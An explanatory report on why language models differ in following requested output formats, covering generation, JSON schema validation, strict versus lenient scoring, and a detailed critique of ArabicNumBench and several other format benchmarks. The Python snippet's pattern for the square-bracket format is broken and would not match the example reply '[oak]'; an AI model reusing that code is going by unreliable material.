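# Why language models given the same prompt differ in following an output format: measuring the gap and finding its cause

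## What it means for a model to follow an output format

A large language model is a program that takes in text (the prompt) and returns text (the reply). Many prompts specify the form of the reply as well as its content. This form is the output format, such as a JSON object, a set of headed sections, or a fixed closing phrase. A model's compliance rate is the share of its replies that follow the format under a stated scoring rule.

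Models doing the same job can differ sharply in how often they follow the required format. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports a small test in which several models had to turn doctors' notes into JSON, a text notation for data that puts names and values inside braces. Mistral returned the proper format every time, but the DeepSeek and Phi models consistently put a formatting tag around the JSON, which made the reply invalid.

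### How a model writes a reply

A model produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows, given the prompt and everything in the reply so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole reply is then a product, which *L²M* (2025) writes in roughly this form:

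$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

In ordinary generation, a model can't erase a token it has already produced. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the first few tokens largely determine the form of the rest. Suppose the prompt asks for a bare JSON object. After an opening brace, the likely continuation is a field name and then the rest of the object. After a code fence (the triple backticks with which models mark a block of code), the likely continuation is the word "json", the object and a closing fence. After "Here is", it's the rest of a sentence. All three replies may contain the same data, but only the first has the requested form.

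How a reply opens limits how often a model can comply. If the whole reply must be a JSON object, it can only open with a brace, or with blank space before one. Suppose a model opens with a brace in 30% of its replies to some prompt, with a code fence in 60% and with "Here is" in 10%. At most 30% of its replies to that prompt can be valid as returned, however good its JSON is.

Developers have used the effect on purpose. *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in which the user asks for a product's name, size, price and color as JSON. The developer writes the reply's opening brace, and Claude continues from the first field to the closing brace. According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the brace "forces Claude to skip the preamble". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists prefilling as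 unsupported from Claude 4.6 on.

A reply can break the required format with its first token. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of how models pick software tools, used a prompt that ended with the cue "tool:" for the model to complete with a name. When the researchers sent the same prompt through a chat template, the hidden markup that turns a conversation into the text a model reads, the models tended to repeat the cue before answering. This broke the format because no permitted answer began with that token.

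These examples don't measure how strongly an opening constrains what follows. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) provides some broader evidence. It found that a model's next-token choices often narrow as its own text accumulates, and that replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens with random ones could widen them again. That experiment wasn't about formats, and an opening largely, but not completely, determines the format of what follows. A model can open with a brace and still add a friendly remark after the object. In models that reason before they answer, the reasoning comes before the visible reply and can change which opening is likely.

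Post-training also affects the opening. This stage follows the initial training on text prediction and teaches a model to follow instructions and reply in certain styles. *FMBench* (2026) notes that models trained on large amounts of data in one format can internalize it, though they then do worse on unfamiliar variants.

A few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples of the task, shifts the model's output probabilities without further training. Anthropic recommends such examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer output format.

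Temperature sets how randomly the software picks the next token. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. At temperature 0, the invented model above would open with a fence every time, so its compliance on that prompt would be 0% instead of at most 30%. However, five of the nine OpenAI and Anthropic models that Verma (2026) tested in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* rejected any request that specified a temperature.

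### A schema and five replies

The instruction "Reply in JSON" leaves a lot unspecified. A schema specifies most of it by describing the allowed fields, types, lengths and values in a form that a machine can check. The small schema below is for a prompt that asks a model to read a customer's review of a watch and return only a matching JSON object, with no code fence and no explanation.

~~~json
{
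  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "product":   {"type": "string"},
    "sentiment": {"enum": ["positive", "negative", "mixed"]},
    "summary":   {"type": "string", "maxLength": 40}
  },
  "required": ["product", "sentiment", "summary"]
}
~~~

*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines the keywords exactly. A value passes `enum` only if it equals one of the listed values. A string passes `maxLength` if it has at most the specified number of characters. An object passes `required` if it has every listed field. A validator is a program that runs these checks.

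*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) defines a schema as a JSON document. A program that only checks whether its input is JSON will therefore accept both the schema and the data it describes.

Now suppose five replies come back to the same prompt.

**Bare JSON**

~~~text
{"product": "watch", "sentiment": "mixed", "summary": "Good battery, weak strap."}
~~~

**The same JSON in a code fence**

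~~~text
```json
{"product": "watch", "sentiment": "mixed", "summary": "Good battery, weak strap."}
```
~~~

**JSON after an introduction**

~~~text
Here is the JSON you asked for:
{"product": "watch", "sentiment": "mixed", "summary": "Good battery, weak strap."}
~~~

**The schema echoed back**

~~~text
{"type": "object", "properties": {"product": {"type": "string"},
"sentiment": {"enum": ["positive", "negative", "mixed"]},
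"summary": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 40}},
"required": ["product", "sentiment", "summary"]}
~~~

**One field too long**

~~~text
{"product": "watch", "sentiment": "mixed",
"summary": "The battery is good for two days, but the strap broke."}
~~~

The last summary has 54 characters, 14 over the limit. The replies are invented, but Verma recorded all four faulty forms from real models, under a prompt that also forbade code fences and explanations.

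How many of the five comply depends on how much of the reply the scorer checks and what it checks for. Under strict scoring, the whole reply must be valid exactly as returned. Under lenient scoring, the scorer may first extract a valid object from the surrounding text. In the table, both rules test only for valid JSON. Full schema validation checks the whole reply, as strict scoring does, and also tests every requirement in the schema.

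| Reply | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring | Full schema validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare JSON | pass | pass | pass |
| JSON in a code fence | fail | pass | fail |
| JSON after an introduction | fail | pass | fail |
| Schema echoed back | pass | pass | fail |
| One field too long | pass | pass | fail |
| **Compliance rate** | **60%** | **100%** | **20%** |

The echoed schema contains no review data, but it still passes both tests for valid JSON. It fails full validation only because of the `required` line. Wright and colleagues specify that a schema without that keyword requires no properties, so the echoed copy would have passed full validation too if the schema had omitted it.

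A scorer could also extract the object first and then check it against the schema. This gives the same 60% as strict scoring, but the passing replies are now the bare one, the fenced one and the one with an introduction. Only one reply passes under both methods, so two people could both report 60% for this model and mostly disagree about which replies passed.

The choice of rule can change the measured pass rate by a fair amount. In Verma's study, 75.7% of 2,896 first attempts passed full validation as returned. The figure rose to 85.8% when replies whose only fault was their wrapping were also counted as passes.

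Researchers combine the checks differently, so a study's rule is more informative than its label. In one test in *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026), a reply had to be a single JSON object with exactly the requested fields and legal values, and the researchers did not repair invalid replies. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) included a requirement that the schema keywords above can't express. On one task, the model had to assign weights to 11 classes that added up to 1. The model's JSON was correct, but the weights often didn't add up to 1, and compliance was 86.2%.

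### Three levels of request

The request so far has been prompt-only. The prompt describes the format and may include the schema, but nothing in the software forces the model to follow it.

The next level up is a provider's JSON mode, which a developer switches on in the request. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documentation describes its version as ensuring valid JSON, except in some edge cases such as a reply that hits its length limit, but not as ensuring that the JSON matches a particular schema. The developer still has to ask for JSON in words, and OpenAI's service returns an error if the string "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation. A working JSON mode would rule out the code fence and the introduction in the example above, but it could still let through the echoed schema and the over-long summary.

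With schema enforcement, a developer supplies the schema as a constraint on the reply instead of as text in the prompt. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer this. Their services use constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the required format. The guarantee covers only the parts of the schema that the service supports. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation lists string length limits as unsupported. Most of the company's software helpers move such a limit into the field's description, and those that validate replies check it afterwards, so the model could still produce a summary of 54 characters.

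This report is about the gap between models when the format is requested only in the prompt. Enforcement can hide that gap, because it prevents a model from opening with a code fence when it otherwise would have. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared the same prompts with and without constrained decoding and found compliance of 92.2% with it and 55.7% without. A compliance rate measured under enforcement therefore reflects both the model and the software enforcing the format. We would learn very little about either model from comparing one under enforcement with another that had only the prompt.

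### What a malformed reply costs

A person reading the fenced reply would hardly notice the fence, but a program that passes the whole reply to a JSON parser, which turns the text into usable data, gets an error instead of data. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026) warn in *FIREBENCH*, a benchmark of instruction following for business software, that a format violation can break the later steps of an automated process even when the answer is right. In *Less Is More* (2026), the developers of a mobile app had this problem with small models that wrapped valid JSON in code fences, and they ended up combining three parsing strategies to handle the replies.

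Evaluations have the same weakness, and there the damage is easier to miss. Many tests of knowledge or reasoning use a program to extract the answer from each reply. A model might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but put half of those correct answers in a form the program can't read. If the program marks them as errors, the model scores 45, and a reader would conclude that it knows far less than it does.

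Something similar happened in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), which tests whether models settle on an answer before they state it. The researchers repeated the experiment on more models and with changed prompts. Under the changed prompts, strict parsing failed for Qwen2.5-3B and GLM-4-9B, so the effect seemed not to carry over. When they relaxed the parser to accept common variants, such as a final answer preceded by a line number, the effect reappeared in both models.

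## Giving one prompt to 71 models: who followed the format

In *ArabicNumBench* (February 2026), Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan gave 71 language models short Arabic number-reading tasks. They recorded whether each reply gave the right number and whether it marked its answer in a form their program recognized. They report that six models marked their answers this way at least 90% of the time, while 44 did so less than 10% of the time, despite having the same worked examples in the prompt.

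That gap is very large, but the study's figures on format aren't very consistent with each other. Some of its most striking comparisons may also be between different prompts rather than different models.

### The tasks, the models and the prompts

Arabic writers use two sets of digits, Western (45) and Eastern Arabic (٤٥). The benchmark has 210 items, 35 in each of six categories. Two categories contain bare numbers, one for each set of digits. The other four put numbers inside addresses, dates, quantities and prices.

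The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies hosting each model, and set the temperature to 0. They don't report which host answered, which could matter if hosts run the same model differently. They tried four prompting strategies:

- **Zero-shot:** the question alone, with no examples.
- **Zero-shot chain of thought:** the question plus an instruction to think step by step. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.
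- **Few-shot:** the question after three worked examples that contain no reasoning.
- **Few-shot chain of thought:** the question after worked examples with the reasoning written out, adapted to Arabic conventions.

Running 71 models under four strategies should give 284 combinations, but Alhumud and colleagues report 281, which makes 59,010 replies at 210 items each. Their table of results by developer covers only 70 models, leaving out the one from MoonshotAI. The total would fit if that model ran under just one strategy, since the other 70 make 280 combinations. This is a guess, but it would also explain why they give 44 models as 62.9% of the total, which is 44 out of 70 rather than 71.

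### How a reply counted as structured

A program searched each reply for an answer in up to six steps, stopping at the first step that found one. The replies in this table are invented, and are in English for convenience.

| Step | What the program looked for | Example reply | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A number after four hash signs | #### 45 | structured |
| 2 | The Arabic phrase for "the final answer" | The house number comes first. The final answer is 45. | structured |
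| 3 | A more general Arabic answer marker | Answer: 45 | structured |
| 4 | The right number among several, using stored information about the item | House 45, postcode 12211 | neither |
| 5 | The last number in the reply | 45 | fallback |
| 6 | No number found | I can't read this. | fallback |

The hash signs come from GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems whose model solutions end that way. The structured output rate is the share of all replies that the first three steps caught:

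$$\text{Structured \%} = \frac{n_1 + n_2 + n_3}{\text{all replies}} \times 100$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of replies caught at step 1, and so on. The researchers don't place step 4 in either group, but the formula divides by all replies, so an answer caught at step 4 lowers a model's structured rate just as a fallback answer does. Alhumud and colleagues don't report how often answers were caught at step 4.

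This scoring is lenient because the marker can appear anywhere in the reply, with any amount of text around it. But it also fails replies that most people would consider perfectly good. A model that answers only "45" gets no credit for structure. By contrast, for the JSON request in the previous section, the bare object was the only reply that passed every check.

The design has the advantage of separating format from correctness. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of multilingual mathematics tests, describes a common extraction rule that looks for a fixed answer phrase in each language and returns nothing if the phrase is missing. The fallback steps in *ArabicNumBench* can still extract the number, so a model that misses the required structure does not automatically lose accuracy.

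### The six models, and the effect of the prompt

These are the six models that reached 90%. The last column converts each rate back into replies.

| Model | Developer | Structured output | Replies out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | Alibaba | 100% | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 100% | 210 |
| Command A | Cohere | 99.52% | 209 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 98.57% | 207 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 98.10% | 206 |
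| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 95.24% | 200 |

The models in this group come from five developers, some of which also have models outside it. GPT-4 and Qwen3 Next 80B were both among the ten most accurate models in the study, but neither is in the group, although close relatives of both are. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since the group includes GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model.

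The choice of prompt greatly affected both accuracy and structure. Alhumud and colleagues report average structured rates only for the two few-shot strategies.

| Strategy | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest accuracy | Mean structured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 28.76% | 0.00% to 92.38% | not given |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 29.65% | 6.67% to 89.52% | not given |
| Few-shot | 74.45% | 17.62% to 99.05% | 7.14% |
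| Few-shot chain of thought | 80.06% | 3.81% to 99.05% | 34.12% |

Adding reasoning to the examples raised mean accuracy by under 6 points but structured output by 27. The rise in structured output came from one phrase, the Arabic for "the final answer", which appeared in nearly all of the structured replies under few-shot chain of thought. It appeared in 29.45% of all replies under that strategy and in at most 1.24% under any other. Not counting that phrase, structured output was under 5% when the examples included reasoning and about 6% or 7% when they didn't.

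The researchers conclude that models can learn the phrase from examples but need the chain-of-thought prompt to activate it. Another possible explanation is that only the examples with reasoning ended in that phrase. If so, the models under plain few-shot prompting had nothing to copy, and the 7.14% figure is weak evidence of how well they follow a format. The researchers don't publish their prompts, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

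### Examples showed the format, but did the prompt require it?

Alhumud and colleagues say they measured whether models follow "demonstrated output formats". They don't describe any instruction to end with the phrase. If there was none, a model that read the number correctly but gave it in a different format still did what the prompt asked. Its low rate would show that it doesn't copy an optional phrase from three examples. This matters if you rely on examples to set a format, but it isn't disobedience, as wrapping JSON in a code fence after being told not to would be.

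Some evidence suggests that strong models treat examples and instructions differently. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested several families of open models on school and competition mathematics. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, using mathematical markup. They then damaged the worked examples, for instance by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX". Accuracy barely fell in most settings, and they concluded that strong models largely ignore the content of examples and follow the instruction.

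But examples did affect how models laid out their answers. When Cheng and colleagues used a standard scorer that took the last number in each reply, models did better with examples than without, because the examples led them to end their replies in a form the scorer could read. Even examples stripped down to "So the answer is ..." helped. When the researchers changed the scorer to read the boxed answer, the advantage disappeared.

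Based on this evidence, I expect at least some of the 44 low-scoring Arabic models would use the phrase if the prompt included an instruction to do so. *ArabicNumBench* doesn't seem to include that test, which would have needed only one extra sentence.

### Which prompt do the low figures describe?

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the study's main example of a capable model that doesn't follow the format. Alhumud and colleagues report that 92.86% of its replies were unstructured. With few-shot prompting, its accuracy was 99.05% without chain of thought but only 30.48% with it.

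The 92.86% unstructured rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably also comes from few-shot prompting alone, because the remaining 7.14% is exactly the average structured rate across models for that prompt. If so, Gemini was average under that prompt, and comparing it with Qwen3 Max would mean comparing models given different prompts, since the researchers present the six models' high rates as few-shot chain-of-thought results.

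Their other example is Gemma 2 27B, also from Google, with 98.57% accuracy and, again, 92.86% unstructured output. Its accuracy was the same under both few-shot strategies, so we can't use it to tell which prompt produced the 92.86%. The remaining 7.14% is 15 replies out of 210, and it would be quite a coincidence for two models and the average of about 70 models to have that rate independently. One explanation is that most models scored exactly 15 under plain few-shot, perhaps because 15 particular items tended to make any model include a marker. The figure would then mostly reflect the test items. Checking this would require item-by-item results, which the researchers don't provide.

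Gemini's drop from 99.05% to 30.48% is also unexplained. A limit on reply length may have caused it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens. The reasoning used up all the tokens, the average answer was zero tokens long, and accuracy was 8.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, so a tight limit could have cut off its replies before it wrote the phrase, and those replies would have counted as unstructured. This is only a guess, because Alhumud and colleagues don't state a limit. The model also did very well under plain few-shot, so this explanation would require that the examples with reasoning made it reason for longer.

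### The averages imply more than six compliant models

The researchers report that the split between six models and 44 holds under few-shot chain of thought, and that the mean structured rate for that strategy is 34.12%. We can infer a lot about the models in between from these figures.

Suppose 70 models ran under that strategy. Their structured rates must add up to 70 × 34.12, or about 2,388 percentage points. The top six contribute 591 of those points. The 44 low models are all below 10%, so they contribute less than 440. The other 20 models have to supply the rest. If $m$ is the average rate of the 44 low models, the average for those 20 is

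$$\frac{70 \times 34.12 - 591.43 - 44m}{20}$$

This gives 89.8% if the low models never produced a marker ($m = 0$), and 67.8% if they were all just under 10%. With 71 models, 21 are in between and the range is 66.2% to 87.2%. Either way, these 20 or so models, which the researchers say least about, must average between roughly 66% and 90%.

None of those models can be above 90%, or it would be counted among the six. For their average to be that high, at least nine of them must be above 50%. So at least 15 models, and possibly as many as 27, used a marker more than half the time. The count of six is then mostly a result of putting the cutoff at 90%. The gap between models would still be large, but the upper group would be far bigger than the researchers describe.

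The figures might instead come from more than one prompt. For example, the researchers may have taken each model's structured rate from whichever strategy gave it the best accuracy. Five of the six top models appear in their table of the ten most accurate, and all five did best under few-shot chain of thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best under plain few-shot, where hardly any model used a marker. If many of the 44 were in Gemini's position, the mean of 34.12% would be consistent with the count of 44. But then the models wouldn't all have received identical examples, and some of the reported gap between them would come from the difference between two prompts.

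I can't tell which explanation is right. A list of every model's structured rate under every strategy would settle it and allow a proper statistical test for two groups. The published tables break down accuracy by strategy for only ten models, and don't break down structured rates by strategy for any model.

### How reliable is the rest of the study?

The accuracy results are at least consistent with each other. Weighting each developer's average by its number of models gives 53.1%, and averaging the four strategies gives 53.2%. The data for these two calculations come from separate tables, so the agreement suggests that the researchers calculated accuracy carefully.

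Those scores may not measure the ability to read Arabic numbers. GPT-4o-mini went from 26.67% with no examples to 97.62% with three. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0% zero-shot and 98.10% when the examples included reasoning. It's unlikely that a model that couldn't read numbers learned to from three examples. More likely, the program misread many zero-shot replies because of their form. An address can contain several numbers, and a program that falls back on the last one may extract the postcode instead of the house number.

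Extraction can have effects this large. Verma scored the same set of mathematics replies with three extraction rules and got accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The lowest score came from a loose rule that sometimes took a number from the middle of the working.

The models may also have trouble with the digits themselves. *1,729 vs. 1729* (2026) found that models become much less accurate when numbers appear in scripts that are rare in their training data, and that few-shot prompts greatly narrow the gap. Both effects could contribute to the Arabic results, and we would need to read the replies to tell them apart.

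Some smaller errors make the study harder to use. The counts of models by developer add up to 89 in the text and 70 in the table. The abstract gives the lowest accuracy as 14.29%, but the results include 0.00%. The table by developer also has a column headed "Format%", which measures how often a correct answer kept the appropriate set of digits, Eastern or Western. Every developer scores above 83% in this column, and a hurried reader could take that as proof that nearly all models follow the format.

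The researchers were also careless with earlier work. They cite Xia, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FoFo*, for the finding that format restrictions reduce reasoning performance by 30% to 95%. But *FoFo* tests how well models follow complicated document formats, and its main results are format scores, from 22.74% to 91.17%. The reference list credits the wrong people for both *FoFo* and *ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of Arabic school exam questions. These mistakes don't change the new results, but they make the paper's details harder to trust.

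*FoFo* supports one of the study's broader conclusions, that following a format and getting the content right are separate abilities. Xia and colleagues found that two models with nearly equal scores on general chat tests could differ by more than 30 points on following a format. This seems to me the safest conclusion to draw from *ArabicNumBench* as well. A model can read almost every number correctly but rarely mark its answer in the expected way, and this is true whichever few-shot prompt produced the figures for Gemma 2 27B.

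Alhumud and colleagues give no link to their data, and publishing the raw data would have resolved most of these problems. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), which compares models on Arabic tasks, publishes all its requests and responses. It also turns off models' reasoning modes and leaves out models where that's impossible, which avoids the kind of truncation that may have affected Gemini.

### The claim that prompting has a ceiling

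Alhumud and colleagues argue from these results that a model's architecture and training limit what prompting can achieve, and that "No prompting strategy can transform a weak instruction-follower into a strong one." They therefore advise people who need structured output to prioritize choosing the right model over improving the prompt.

They measured something narrower than that. They tried four strategies on a fixed set of models, and many models kept low structured rates. They didn't vary architecture or training, so they have no direct evidence that either one causes the low rates. The two papers they cite in support are about training models to follow instructions, and evidence that training helps doesn't show that prompting can't.

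Four strategies are also a small sample of the possible prompts, as the researchers acknowledge in their limitations. None of the four includes a direct instruction describing the format, which is the obvious thing to try when a model doesn't pick it up from examples. The results are therefore weak evidence of a ceiling.

The reported averages count against the strongest version of the claim. Under plain few-shot, the mean structured rate was 7.14%, so the rates of all 70 models add up to about 500 percentage points. Six models at 90% or more would add up to at least 540. At least one of the six top models must therefore have been below 90% under plain few-shot and become a top model when the examples changed. If the suspicion about the 15 items is right, all six may have been near 7%.

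A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Some models may respond much less than others to any prompt, and training is a plausible reason. To show this, researchers would have to state the format explicitly, try several wordings, and find models that still fail. They would then have to compare versions of a model that differ only in training.

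## Checking whether the gap appears with other formats and models

The gap in *ArabicNumBench* concerned one closing phrase, which the prompt may not have required. Other researchers explicitly asked for a format, and their results depend heavily on which one. When a prompt asks for JSON, most models tested in 2026 return it nearly every time. Large gaps between models remain for less common formats, for prompts that allow no extra text, and for schemas with many requirements.

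### How to repeat the comparison

To test whether models follow a format, the prompt has to ask for it explicitly. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), four models, including GPT-4o, solved school mathematics problems without any guidance on format. They answered between 77% and 85% of the problems correctly, but none of their replies was valid JSON. This shows what the models do by default rather than whether they follow a requested format.

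The design of *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) is easy to copy. In July 2026, Parikh sent 44 models the same 31 very short prompts, such as "Name a tree", each with many acceptable answers. One added sentence specified the format, and the software did not enforce it. Each model received every prompt four times per format at a requested temperature of 1, for a total of 124 replies per model and format. The questions are so easy that task difficulty is unlikely to cause a malformed reply.

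| Format | A reply that complies | Models complying at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | `{"word": "oak"}` | 43 of 44 |
| XML | `<word>oak</word>` | 41 of 44 |
| YAML | `word: oak` | 37 of 44 |
| CSV | `word`, then `oak` on the next line | 39 of 44 |
| Square brackets | `[oak]` | 43 of 44 |

XML, YAML and CSV are, like JSON, common text notations for data. To add another format, you need one sentence for the prompt and one pattern for the program that checks the replies. For JSON, Parikh's sentence was: "Reply with JSON only, in the form {"word": "<your answer>"}." A strict check for all five formats could look like this in Python:

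~~~python
import re

PATTERNS = {
    "json":     r'\{\s*"word"\s*:\s*"[^"]+"\s*\}',
    "xml":      r'<word>[^<]+</word>',
    "yaml":     r'word: *[^\n]+',
    "csv":      r'word\r?\n[^\n]+',
    "brackets": r'\+\]',
}

def complies(fmt, reply):
    return re.fullmatch(PATTERNS[fmt], reply.strip()) is not None
~~~

With `fullmatch`, a reply passes only if all of it fits the pattern. Replacing it with `search` makes the scoring lenient, because a reply then passes if the pattern appears anywhere in it. Parikh's program strips off the wrapper and reads the answer inside, which suggests lenient scoring. If so, a code fence around the JSON didn't count as a failure, and strict scoring might give lower figures.

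Ten models account for all 17 cases in the table where a model fell below 90% in one of the five formats. The other 34 models complied in every format. Two of the ten, Granite and MythoMax, produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, or roughly one reply in 124. The counts don't show how far below 90% the rest fell, but anyone could work that out from the raw replies, which Parikh published.

Parikh studied answer diversity and mainly found that asking for JSON makes different models' answers more alike. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", the most common answer made up 41% of replies in ordinary chat and 64% in JSON.

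Parikh acknowledges a weakness in the test of formats, which is that each format had only one wording. The CSV sentence was the longest of the five and asked for two lines. The YAML sentence put quotation marks around its template, and a model might have copied them. The wording could therefore partly explain the lower counts for these formats. Anyone repeating the test should write several wordings for each format.

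### A test of 256 models

Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) tested far more models in *When Models Can't Follow*, but their results are harder to interpret. In October 2025 they took all 331 models on OpenRouter and kept the 256 that could name the capital of France. They sent each model 20 prompts, once each, at temperature 0. A program compared every reply with an expected output, first strictly and then allowing for some variations, such as code fences. The overall pass rate was 43.7%, with one model passing all 20 tests and ten passing none.

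Young and colleagues write that on more complex constraints models "either succeeded completely or failed catastrophically", with few cases in between. Their evidence for this split, which resembles the one in *ArabicNumBench*, is thin. Each model tried each prompt only once, and a single attempt can only pass or fail. Their main example is a test of whether models can write about a well-known subject without using a common letter. However, the prompt they print for it asks the model to copy a sentence it is given, which doesn't show whether the model can avoid a letter. They also report a 96.1% pass rate for this test, but elsewhere they say the easiest of the 20 tests had a pass rate of 80.1%.

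The JSON test also has two reported pass rates, 14.8% in the text and 5.5% in the table of hardest tests, which would be 38 models and 14 models. Both figures measure more than JSON compliance, because the prompt listed seven words and told the model to remove those with repeated letters, alphabetize the rest and return a JSON array. A model that left "apple" in the list would fail even if its JSON was valid. Young and colleagues say that most models wrote valid JSON and that many failed on details such as spaces. But the printed prompt doesn't mention spaces, and they describe their program as tolerating them.

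Another of their tests is closer to a pure test of format. It asked models to copy a short JSON object exactly, with no puzzle to solve, and 48.0% passed, which is surprisingly low for a copying task. One possible reason is that the printed prompt puts single quotation marks around the object, so a model that copied those too may have failed. Ten of the 20 tests are copying tasks, and most have the same ambiguity about whether to copy the quotation marks.

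Young and colleagues also limited each reply to 10 seconds, although their initial check had allowed 30. Models that reason before they answer can easily take longer than 10 seconds, and the researchers acknowledge that the limit may have hurt some models. It's hard to tell how much. They report that 99.4% of requests succeeded, so if a timeout counted as a failed request, the limit affected at most about 31 of the 5,120 results. But the ten models that passed nothing account for 200 failures, and a model that can name the capital of France should be able to copy the number 10007. Perhaps those models returned empty or cut-off replies that still counted as successful requests, in which case their zeros mostly reflect the set-up.

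This study is decent evidence that models differ a lot in following short, exact instructions, but poor evidence of how many of them can write JSON on request.

### Plain requests for JSON mostly succeed

A larger test of JSON from April 2026 gave very different results, with no sign of two groups of models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a passage, a question and a JSON schema, and asked for a matching object. They set the temperature to 0 and turned reasoning off where they could. A reply passed if it parsed as JSON and satisfied the schema. On 5,000 Wikipedia-based records, pass rates ran from 85.8% for GPT-OSS-20B to 99.9% for GPT-5.4, and 17 of the 21 models were above 96%.

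The spread was larger on the other two sets of records, one from scanned documents and the other from recordings of meetings. The models received both sets as text transcripts.

| Source | Records | Average input, in tokens | Share of schemas rated hard | Lowest and highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 919 | 61% | 85.8% to 99.9% |
| Scanned documents | 209 | 527 | 88% | 74.6% to 99.5% |
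| Meetings | 115 | 7,373 | 98% | 53.9% to 99.1% |

The scanned documents were shorter than the Wikipedia passages, but most models still did worse on them, so input length can't be the whole explanation. The harder schemas, which have lists of objects or at least three levels of nesting, are a plausible cause. Another is the limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which could have cut off some of the larger objects.

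This study warrants some caution for two reasons. Singh and colleagues don't mention code fences in their definition of a pass, so it's unclear whether a fenced object counted. They also tested their own company's model, Interfaze-Beta, although its 97.5% pass rate on the Wikipedia records doesn't stand out.

The newest results, from October 2026, come from *EHR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on recruitment tasks in Chinese. In one task, the model compared a résumé with a job and returned a verdict and a written analysis as JSON. Each model produced 872 replies. The scoring was lenient, since the program accepted JSON inside a code fence or in the middle of other text. Eleven models passed between 97.8% and 100% of the time, but MiniMax-M3 passed only 34.2%.

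The 34.2% describes MiniMax-M3's performance on the analysis task, not its ability to write JSON in general. Yang and colleagues also asked for JSON in two ranking tasks, where a reply had to list every candidate or job exactly once, and MiniMax-M3 produced a complete list in 472 of 477 cases. The analysis task requires a long passage of prose inside a JSON string, where one unescaped quotation mark or line break makes the whole object unreadable. This may be what went wrong. If so, lenient scoring wouldn't help, because the fault would be inside the object.

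The opposite happened with GLM-5.3. Its JSON was readable in 871 of 872 analysis replies, but it failed to return a complete list in 43 of the 361 job-ranking tasks. Seven models had at most one such failure. So a model can almost always write readable JSON and still break a requirement about what the JSON contains.

Some open models do much worse on plain JSON. In *The Format Tax*, six open models with up to about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) followed prompt-only requests for JSON 65.0% of the time. Averaged over four formats, the models ranged from 36.1% for SmolLM3-3B to 77.6% for Qwen3-8B. Size doesn't fully explain these results, because Qwen3-8B did slightly better than Qwen3-32B, and the panel tested by Singh and colleagues included 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models with rates above 97%. The tasks also differed, as *The Format Tax*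 used reasoning problems, whereas Singh and colleagues mostly asked models to find facts in a passage.

### Less familiar formats still separate the models

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a small gap for one format and a very large gap for another in the same seven models. They asked for short business texts, such as marketing emails. Each prompt included between 1 and 20 requirements from a list of 21, and they scored each requirement separately. One requirement was to organize the body into lists using only dashes, and another was to respond in JSON.

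| Model | Lists with dashes | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 7% | 97% |

The models in the first column are spread across nearly the whole range. Some of that spread may come from the scoring. The program passed a reply if at least half of its lines started with a dash. An email with a subject line, a greeting, an introduction and a sign-off could fail even if its body was a proper list. A model that used asterisks instead of dashes would also fail, but that seems fair, since the prompt specified dashes.

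The scores in the JSON column are probably too high. A reply that didn't parse because of a minor error could still get partial credit, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more as passes. Another requirement was to open the reply with a special marker, and a reply that does so can't be valid JSON as a whole. Prompts contained 10.5 of the 21 requirements on average, so these two must often have appeared together, yet Llama 3.3 70B scored over 99% on both. The scoring program must have given credit for broken JSON or looked for the marker inside the object, so these figures don't show that the replies would have passed strict scoring.

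Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity more directly in *FIREBENCH*. They gave 11 models reasoning and reading questions under 21 formats and coding problems under three, and used a program to check the results. The share of replies that met the format ranged from 39.9% for the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B to 86.9% for GPT-4.1.

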